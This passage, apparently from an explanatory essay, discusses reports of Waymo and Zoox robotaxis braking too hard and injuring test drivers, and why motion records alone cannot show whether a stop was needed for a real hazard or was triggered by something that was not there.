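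In *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*, Estrada (2026) reports that injuries rose significantly as the companies, particularly Waymo, expanded into new cities and drove more test miles. The increase therefore does not show that the cars became rougher. However, Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, more than a year after the recall. In *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, Hively (2026) reports that some passengers have also complained of sudden stops, but these accounts do not show how common the stops are.

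Some of this braking was necessary. Richman describes a Waymo car that braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. A stop for children and a stop for imaginary debris could have the same peak deceleration and jerk, so no one could tell from a record of the car's motion alone whether a stop was necessary. A driver behind who can see the children might be able to tell. But when the car brakes for something that does not exist, that driver sees nothing on the road ahead to slow down for.
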